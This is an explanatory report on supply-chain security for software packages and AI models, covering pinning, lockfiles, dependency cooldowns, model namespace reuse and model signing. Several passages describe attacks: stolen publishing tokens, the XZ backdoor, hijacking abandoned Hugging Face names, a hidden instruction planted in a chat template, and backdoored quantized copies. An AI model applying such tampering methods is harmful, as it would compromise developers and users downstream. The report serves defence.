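Vetting and pinning were developers' two main protections long before agents could review packages. Vetting means examining a component before adopting it, and pinning means fixing it to one exact version or file so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Vetting works best against fakes, such as the model that posed as an OpenAI release. It does much less against takeovers like LiteLLM's, where the component was sound when the developer chose it. Pinning and waiting a few days before each update would have protected most projects from most of the well-known takeovers of 2025 and 2026.

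### Five checks, cheapest first

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the component needed? | Every problem with a component that the developer then leaves out | Problems with the components that stay |
| Who publishes it? | Imitations from unfamiliar accounts | Takeovers of the genuine account |
| Which format is it in, and does installing it run a script? | Pickle files, Python files that come with a model, installation scripts | Altered templates, tokenizers and weights; package code that runs later |
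| Does the released file match the public source? | Code that an attacker added outside the source | Malicious code in the source itself |
| What does it do on an isolated machine without credentials? | Code that acts at once | Code that waits for a certain date, system or trigger |

Leaving out one package often also removes several that it depends on. In a sample of GitHub projects analyzed in *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025), the median project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. Dropping one direct dependency might therefore also remove a dozen transitive ones, unless the remaining packages need them.

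Checking the publisher's name takes a minute but doesn't guarantee that a package is safe. On 19 May 2026, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's official Python package for one of its cloud services. Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, reports that Microsoft withdrew them about two hours after the first upload.

In that case, checking the source would have worked better, because the package's GitHub repository had no version tags, build records or matching source for the three releases. Comparing every file with the source takes longer, because build programs legitimately add and rearrange files.

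A model's file list shows whether the weights are in safetensors or pickle and whether Python files come with them. For a package, the comparable check is whether installing it runs a script. In June 2026, attackers put such a script in at least 32 releases of Red Hat's npm packages. Version 12 of npm blocks these scripts unless the user allows them, according to Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026). Blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped the malware in durabletask, which ran when a program imported the package. Nesbitt notes in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (2026) that Python's installer can also run a package's build code just to determine which other packages it needs.

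Running a component in isolation takes the most effort, and the test can still miss malware. The durabletask malware acted only on Linux, so a developer who tried the package on a Mac would have seen nothing unusual. Isolation is still useful in such cases because malware has little to steal from a machine without credentials. If the component stays on that machine, the protection also covers later versions.

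The other checks apply only to the version the developer examined. If each of the search tool's eighty packages had one new release a month, the developer would have 960 new versions to check every year.

### Scores, lists and internal mirrors

OpenSSF's Scorecard is a program that rates a project's security practices, so that developers don't have to investigate each project themselves. According to He et al., it covers 18 practices, including pinning dependencies. The score reflects how the maintainers work, not what a particular release contains. An attacker who steals a publishing token can therefore publish a malicious release under the project's name and good score. There seems to be little evidence on whether high-scoring projects suffer fewer takeovers, though a low score is a sensible reason to look more closely.

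A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a product and their versions, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. A company that has one can quickly tell whether it uses a component that has turned out to be malicious, although neither list stops an attack. Programs can do this check. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced that Dependabot now compares projects' packages with OpenSSF's shared collection of malware reports, if the owner has turned on malware alerts.

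Malware may already have taken passwords by the time an alert arrives. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the TanStack JavaScript packages. Grafana Labs noticed suspicious activity that day and replaced many of its access tokens, but according to Schneider, it missed one. A list of packages would not have helped Grafana find that token. The attackers used it to keep reading the company's repositories and demanded a ransom five days later.

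An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) currently offers less than a software bill of materials (SBOM) because no mature service checks a project's models against published warnings. The arguments for both lists rely more on this kind of reasoning than on measurements of harm avoided.

Some companies control what their developers can download from public registries by routing requests through an internal mirror or proxy. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that refuses any npm or PyPI release less than seven days old. In its first twelve days it refused 71 downloads, or about six a day. Those Jurković examined were ordinary releases of popular packages. These figures give some idea of how often such a rule blocks downloads at one company, but not of how often it stops an attack.

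### From a version range to a hash

Pinning can be loose or strict. Suppose a project uses version 2.4.1 of a package.

| What the project specifies | What a later installation can bring in |
|---|---|
| A range, such as 2.4.1 or later but below 3.0 | Any new release in the range, even one published a minute ago |
| The exact version, 2.4.1 | The same version of this package, but new versions of the packages it needs |
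| A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies | The same versions throughout |
| A lockfile with the hash of every file | Only files identical to the recorded ones |

Version ranges are popular because they let bug fixes arrive automatically. Datadog Security Labs point out in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that a new release within the range can still be malicious, even though by convention it shouldn't break existing programs. They also report that half of the organizations in a Datadog study had used at least one package within a day of its release.

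A lockfile greatly reduces the chance of installing a malicious release that is available only briefly. LiteLLM's malicious March releases were on PyPI for 152 minutes. A project that updated its lockfile once a week, at a random time, would have had a 1.5% chance of updating during that window. A project that accepted any new version and reinstalled its packages every hour would almost certainly have installed a malicious release.

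Hashes protect against a smaller risk, that an attacker adds a malicious file to a version users have already pinned. PyPI has not let anyone reuse a filename since 2015, when Stufft announced the change in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, so an attacker can't replace an existing file. But a release often contains several files for different systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a years-old release, and pip might then have chosen it for some machines. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the rule that now prevents this. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method, but advises users not to rely on the new rule yet.

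Version tags on GitHub offer much weaker protection, as the attack on Trivy showed. In a separate attack on 24 June 2026, an attacker moved 23 tags of codfish/semantic-release-action, a tool that automates software releases, to a malicious commit (a saved state of the repository). Projects that referred to the tool by tag ran the malicious code the next time they used it. Schneider notes that a project could have avoided this by specifying the hash of an earlier commit.

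A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the developer recorded the hash. If the file was already malicious, pinning keeps it in the project.

### Why a name does not identify a model

On Hugging Face, developers can pin a model by setting its revision to a commit hash in the line that loads it. A branch name, such as "main", is not enough, because it always points to the newest commit. If another line loads the tokenizer, that line needs a fixed revision too.

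Python files in the model's own repository come from the same revision as the weights. But a configuration can also point to Python files in another repository, whose revision Transformers sets separately with `code_revision`. A developer who pins only the model's revision may still receive new code from the other repository.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows the risk of relying on a model's name alone. The researchers work for Unit 42, which gave the earlier warning about re-registered account names. They looked through the Hugging Face models offered on Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, and found several that Google still marked as verified after their authors had deleted their accounts.

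The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name, with code that opened a connection to their server. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to the isolated environment around it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of GitHub projects, some well known, that referred to models whose authors' names anyone could register.

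After the researchers reported this in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. A fixed revision protects users even without these scans, because the attacker's new repository would not contain the old commit. The loading software would stop with an error instead of fetching the attacker's model.

The error also means the program stops working if the original model disappears. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a model thoroughly and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage. They also suggest searching a project's code for model names, including in comments and default settings.

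### When pinning backfires

Developers often pin the packages they chose themselves but not the packages those depend on. He et al. tested this practice on 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm. They worked out what each would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, once under its own version rules and once with every direct dependency pinned.

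They then counted the links between packages that still accepted new versions automatically. Each is a possible way in for a malicious update.

| Average per project | Own version rules | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links that accept new versions automatically | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Packages with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning reduced the number of open links by only about 1%, because most packages in a project are transitive dependencies, and other people decide which versions those packages accept. It also increased the number of vulnerable packages in projects by about a quarter.

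The effect depends on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of open links by about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n),

where n is the number of packages. With 80 packages this comes to −0.15, or about 14% fewer open links. The benefit vanishes at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large. With 1,500 packages, pinning leads to about 10% more open links.

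Pinning can backfire because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose a project uses packages A and B, and B needs version 1.3 or later of A. If the project accepts any 1.x version of A, one copy can serve both. If the project pins A to 1.2, npm has to install a second, newer copy for B. That copy may need further packages, and each of these may accept new versions automatically.

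In most other systems, including Python's, the installer must find one version of each package that works for everything that depends on it. He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to help little there, but not to make things worse. Their figures assume that nobody updates the pinned packages for a year, so a team that updates them more often would have fewer vulnerable packages than the table shows.

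Despite its title, *Pinning Is Futile* recommends that people who build applications save a lockfile with their code, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. It also suggests leaving pinning out of security scores such as Scorecard's, because pinning is a poor indicator of how exposed a project is.

A package's lockfile doesn't protect the people who install that package, so He and colleagues simulated the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pinning their dependencies and reviewing every update. The average reach of an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages fell by 30%. It would fall by 76% if npm let packages pass on their whole lockfiles. These estimates are optimistic because the researchers assumed that the maintainers would recognise every malicious update immediately.

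### How long should a project wait?

Even a project with a lockfile has to update its dependencies sometimes, and an update can bring in newly released malware. A cooldown reduces this risk by excluding releases that have been public for less than a set time. It works if somebody discovers the malware and the registry removes the release before the cooldown ends.

Many attacks last only hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that malicious versions of chalk and debug, two very popular npm packages, were available for about two hours. According to Datadog Security Labs, malware in axios, another npm package, was discovered about three hours after release. Schneider says an attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, lasted four to five hours.

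| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would a one-day wait have worked? | Three days? | Seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | No | No | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 34 days | No | No | No |

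XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems. An attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust, then planted hidden code that served as a backdoor. Maric recounts that Andres Freund, a software engineer, investigated because remote logins were using too much processor time, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. A project that waited seven days before installing new releases could still have installed the backdoor 27 days before Freund disclosed it.

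Most attacks appear to be discovered quickly. In *package managers need to cool down* (2026), Nesbitt cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. But the review could include only discovered attacks. If others are still hidden, waiting a week would stop a smaller share than eight in ten.

A cooldown also delays security fixes by w days unless the rule exempts them. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing routine updates but proposes security updates immediately. Renovate, a similar tool, can lift the wait when somebody publishes a security advisory. Fixes that maintainers release without an advisory are still delayed.

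Schneider warns that broad Renovate rules can hold back security updates as well as routine ones, and has seen teams pay less attention to advisories after adopting a cooldown. Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs and Linux, waits a day before accepting new npm and PyPI releases. It advises users against adding their own wait, which would delay urgent fixes a second time.

A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx installed a malicious package that had been public for 77 minutes, although the project had set a seven-day wait. Nesbitt explains that the project used an old version of pnpm, an alternative to npm, that ignored the setting because it did not support it. Credentials stolen from that person's machine contributed to another malicious release a week later. The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise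 a setting.

Python developers can set pip and uv to ignore releases less than seven days old, as pipx's *Dependency cooldown* shows. But Schneider notes that pip's option does nothing with some internal mirrors, because they don't provide upload times. A team can test its cooldown by trying to install a version released that morning.

Few projects had set a cooldown before it became a default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. Of the 75 that did so purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from a program that checks settings. This suggests that good defaults and automatic warnings may achieve more than advice.

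Developers can apply the same rule to models by choosing a revision that is at least a week old. The wait may protect them less, because fewer people examine models than examine popular packages. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks, so waiting a week would not have been enough to avoid them.

### What if everybody waited?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns protect people who wait because those who don't serve as unpaid testers and get hacked first. It argues that if everybody waited a week, nobody would discover the malware until the week was over.

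Some discoveries depend on people who install a release early. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because a user's computer froze. The maintainers of xinference, a package for running AI models, withdrew malicious versions in April after a user's report. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running an affected release.

But security companies also actively look for malware. A researcher at one of them reported LiteLLM's October release after 27 minutes, and others found the Paperclip attacker's first PyPI package in under two hours. Programs such as Datadog's GuardDog can examine a package before anyone installs it. This work would continue even if every ordinary user waited to install new releases, because companies would still have a commercial reason to do it.

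The objection is therefore strongest for malware that scanners don't recognise. If every project waited, this malware would be discovered later. The delay probably wouldn't affect everyone equally, because projects choose different waits and those with short ones would give the others some warning. This would still be unfair to the people who install first.

The essay argues for an upload queue instead, in which the registry delays every new release before anyone can install it. Scanners could then check releases before they harmed anyone, and no project would have to configure a cooldown. But the registry would need its own exceptions for urgent fixes, and malware that the scanners missed would still reach users after the delay.

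Attackers may also adapt to either system. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to write malware that does nothing until the usual wait is over. This would defeat a cooldown if nobody read the code in the meantime, but it would also give researchers several more days to find the malware before it did any harm.

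## What does a signature on a package or model prove?

A pinned hash shows that a file has not changed since the developer recorded the hash, but not who made the file. A signature adds cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or account approved those exact files. It doesn't show that the files are safe or that the signer is honest.

### Signing a model of several files

A signer traditionally has two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

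The signing software calculates a hash for each of the model's files. It lists the file names and hashes in a document called a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key. The publisher then puts the signature next to the model.

The user's software recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with those in the manifest. It also checks that the signature matches the manifest and that the signer is the person or organization the user expected.

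Suppose a laboratory signs a model that consists of two files, the weights and a chat template. The weights' hash begins with 7c41 and the template's with e02b. An attacker who controls a download site adds a hidden instruction to the template, so its hash now begins with 95d8. The attacker may then try to hide the change.

| What the attacker changes | Do the files match the manifest? | Does the signature match the manifest? | Is the signer the laboratory? |
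|---|---|---|---|
| The template | No | Yes | Yes |
| The template and the manifest | Yes | No | Can't tell |
| The template and the manifest, with a new signature from the attacker's own key | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, only the signer's identity reveals the attack. A user who checks that the model has a valid signature, but not who signed it, would accept the model. The attacker could also delete the signature, which works against anyone who accepts unsigned models. Or they could offer an old version that has a known flaw and a signature that is still valid.

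A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a model's weights unchanged, alters the accompanying code and metadata, and uploads the model again. A signature on the weights alone would still be valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS as a common standard. One OMS signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. OMS works with any model format and keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

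### Signing without a permanent key

Private keys are a burden because developers have to store them for years without losing or leaking them. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system that relies on such keys. Few publishers used it, and nobody could verify many of their signatures, so PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures.

Sigstore, a free service that OMS supports, avoids permanent keys. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how it works:

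1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account, typically for only 10 minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest. It no longer needs the private key after that.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It returns a proof of the entry, which the publisher uploads with the model.

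An automated build process can sign in the same way, using an identity from the service that runs it. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log records the signing time.

Publishers can also search the log for signatures they didn't make, which would suggest that somebody had broken into their account. The idea comes from a similar log for website certificates, created after a 2011 attack on the certificate company DigiNotar. Such a log doesn't prevent misuse, and people can use it to detect misuse only if they check it.

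Signing takes little time for most models. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed models of up to 48 gigabytes in less than 2.3 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, whose repository was almost 2,300 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. Hashing the files took nearly all of that time, and the signature itself added about half a second.

### Provenance and Trusted Publishing

A signature from a person's account shows who approved a package, but not which source code it came from. That information is called provenance, and SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built, defines a standard record for it. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, the record gives the repository and commit, the workflow that created the package and the date of its entry in Sigstore's log.

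PyPI publishes signed statements of this kind, called attestations, alongside packages. For example, the attestation for version 26.0 of the `packaging` package shows that the release came from the GitHub repository `pypa/packaging` through a workflow named `publish.yml` (snarky.ca, *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*).

Trusted Publishing controls who may upload a package. PyPI verifies the identity of the project's build process and issues a token that soon expires, so the project doesn't need the usual stored token, which could be stolen and used until somebody revoked it. The build process can use the same identity to sign attestations, and PyPI's official tool for GitHub does so automatically.

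Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends Trusted Publishing because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is fair for stored tokens like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March, provided the project also revokes its old tokens, which Ultralytics failed to do. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after that theft, but in October an attacker made its build process upload malware.

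### Should every model have a signature?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should introduce signing now because attackers are already exploiting the supply chain for open models. They cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. A hub could make signing the default when a publisher uploads a model, then check the signature and show users the result.

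They also consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools for open models are still changing too quickly, and that any solution would cost too much. Their measurements answer the cost objection well. On changing tools, they argue that hubs can add signing without waiting for frameworks such as PyTorch, which also seems reasonable.

The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss, because the people behind the fake OpenAI and Llama models could have signed them too. Signing would have helped against those attacks only if users had insisted on a signature from OpenAI or Meta. Meiklejohn and colleagues built the tool they recommend, but they acknowledge its main limit, which is that a signature does not show what a model does or how it was trained.

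To fill part of that gap, they propose that trainers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that locks in the contents without revealing them. A trainer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the data while keeping the rest secret. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds. However, a trainer could commit to one dataset and train on another, and there is no practical way yet to prove that a large model was trained on the committed data.

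### Who signs, and who checks?

Some large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has tested automatic signing on its model hub, Kaggle. Hugging Face lets publishers sign changes to their repositories with permanent keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used this feature.

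Signing is more common for Python packages. Sigstore reported that just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects on PyPI published attestations when PyPI introduced them in November 2024. In 2025, 17% of all uploads included an attestation, and more than 20% came through Trusted Publishing, according to PyPI (2025). By the end of that year, more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, which is roughly 7% of the packages on PyPI but probably includes many of the most active ones.

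Checking signatures is less automatic than creating them. Python's new lockfile format, pylock.toml, can record the publisher named in each attestation. But according to snarky.ca, users need their own code to compare this record with PyPI's, or have to notice a suspicious change when they read the lockfile. For models, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that enforcing signatures at download is still manual.

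Coding agents seldom add such checks either. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) searched 711,923 file changes by agents, of which 9,659 were to files that automate testing and releases. Only 23 of these (0.24%) mentioned a program that verifies signatures. Seven of the 23 added a check, and none removed one or made it optional. These figures suggest that most projects have no check for an agent to break, though some may verify signatures in files that the agents didn't touch.

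### Why developers don't bother

Signing protects users only if the publisher signs and the user verifies the signature. Publishers have little reason to sign if nobody checks, and users have little reason to set up checks when most components are unsigned. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, name limited incentives and uneven infrastructure as reasons for slow adoption.

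The tools are also hard to use. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 3,900 GitHub issues from a four-year period on Sigstore and four other tools that tie signatures to accounts. Two researchers developed categories from a sample, and a language model applied them to the rest.

Users complained especially often about command-line programs, verification, and the rules for whose signatures to accept. One user had to read a tool's source code and experiment because its documentation didn't explain how to connect it to Amazon's key storage. Another couldn't log in from a Linux environment on Windows without setting up the tool by hand. Kalu and colleagues conclude that developers using these tools no longer have to manage keys but have more to configure.

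A mistake in that configuration can make the check worthless. In the two-file example, a rule that accepted any valid signature would have let the attacker's version through.

Complaints about several of the tools fell over time, perhaps because their developers fixed common problems. The study covers only people who tried the tools and reported trouble, so it doesn't measure how many developers never considered signing. Nearly half of the complaints were about one product, HashiCorp Vault, which companies use for much more than signing.

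### Five attacks

The table assumes that the user checks both the signature and the signer's identity.

| Attack | Does the signature stop it? | Under what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters a file on a mirror | Yes | The signature covers that file |
| A thief uploads a release with a stolen publishing password | Usually | The thief can't also sign as the publisher, and the user rejects unsigned releases |
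| An attacker hijacks the build process | Usually not | It can help if the provenance shows which source code the process used and the user checks this |
| The author is malicious | No | A list of accepted signers can help if the author isn't on it |
| The model had a backdoor before somebody signed it | No | None; the user needs other evidence about the model |

Protection against altered copies matters because components often reach users indirectly, through internal mirrors or even by hand on offline networks. Kalu and Davis point out that a registry's login rules and audit logs don't cover these copies, whereas a signature travels with the file. A lockfile gives similar protection once the developer has recorded the hash of a genuine file. A signature also protects the first download, when the developer has no trustworthy hash to compare.

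The March attack on LiteLLM shows why users have to reject unsigned releases. The attackers uploaded the files directly with a stolen token, so they couldn't have produced an attestation from LiteLLM's build process. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so its earlier releases probably had no attestations either, and their absence from the malicious files would not have looked unusual.

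A stolen password is more dangerous if the thief can also use it to sign models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype in which the hub automatically signs each model under the uploader's account. This makes signing effortless, but someone who broke into the account could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it. The real owner might notice the entry in the public log afterwards.

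LiteLLM's own process made the malicious Docker images in October, so their signatures were genuine, and a user who checked the signatures would have accepted the images. An ordinary PyPI attestation would probably have passed too, because it identifies the repository that ran the workflow, which was the genuine one even though the code came from the attacker's. A more detailed record of the source might have shown the extra hyphen in the attacker's version of the name, but only someone who compared the two names could have noticed it.

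### Signed originals and unsigned copies

A laboratory may sign its weights and have trained no backdoor into them, but most people who run models on ordinary computers use a copy that somebody else has quantized. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so the model takes up less memory. Quantizing changes the file, so the laboratory's signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy just as validly.

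A user could check whether a converted model matches the signed original by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Anyone can similarly rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, from source and get identical files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to reproduce their files.

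The missing information was the build environment, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. GGUF has no field for it. These details can affect rounding, and even a tiny difference can change how the converter stores a group of weights.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. For the common four-bit type, they could not reproduce any of the files from the published information alone. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact treatment of each part of the weights, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They also found a setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Converters could therefore make most new copies checkable with little effort by recording what they did and publishing the calibration data they used.

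A matching copy would show only that the converter did not tamper with the model. If the original weights contain a backdoor, including one designed to appear only after quantization, a faithful conversion reproduces it.

### Why sign anyway?

Signing gives publishers a reason to be careful, because they can't easily deny having approved a file that carries their signature. This matters most for publishers with a reputation to lose. An attacker who signs with a throwaway email account loses only that account, though users can block it.

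A signed record of a release's source, called an attestation, can also speed up investigations. After the March attack, LiteLLM's team had to check earlier versions by hand, and an outside company reviewed them again, according to Dholakia and Jaff. If each version had come with an attestation, a program could have done part of that work. Attestations can also help show how an attacker got in. A malicious release with an attestation from the project's own process points to a hijacked build, while one without suggests a stolen token. deps.dev credits PyPI's attestations with helping during the Ultralytics incident, which involved both.

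Google (2025) hopes to extend this to AI by adding tamper-proof records to signed models, which could automate much of the response to an attack. If a dataset turned out to contain poisoned examples, a company could look up which of its models were trained on it. That would require publishers to record their datasets accurately, which few do now.

The strongest argument is probably that software can enforce signature rules, so a company doesn't have to rely on each developer to remember them. Kliukovkin has proposed one for KServe, a platform that runs models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes can already require a signature on the program that runs a model, but KServe often downloads the model itself after that check. Under the proposal, the part of KServe that downloads the model would also verify its signature and block startup if the check failed.

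Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. The proposal is still under review, and it wouldn't detect changes to the files after the model has started.

A company can't sensibly reject every unsigned package yet. If the search tool's eighty packages had attestations at the same rate as PyPI's uploads in 2025, only about 14 would pass. A more practical rule is to block an update if the previous version had an attestation and the new one doesn't, or if the new attestation names a different repository. This would catch many uploads made with stolen tokens and rarely interrupt ordinary work. It would also apply to a coding agent that installs packages without asking. But it would probably have let LiteLLM's October release through,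 so the company would still need a cooldown.
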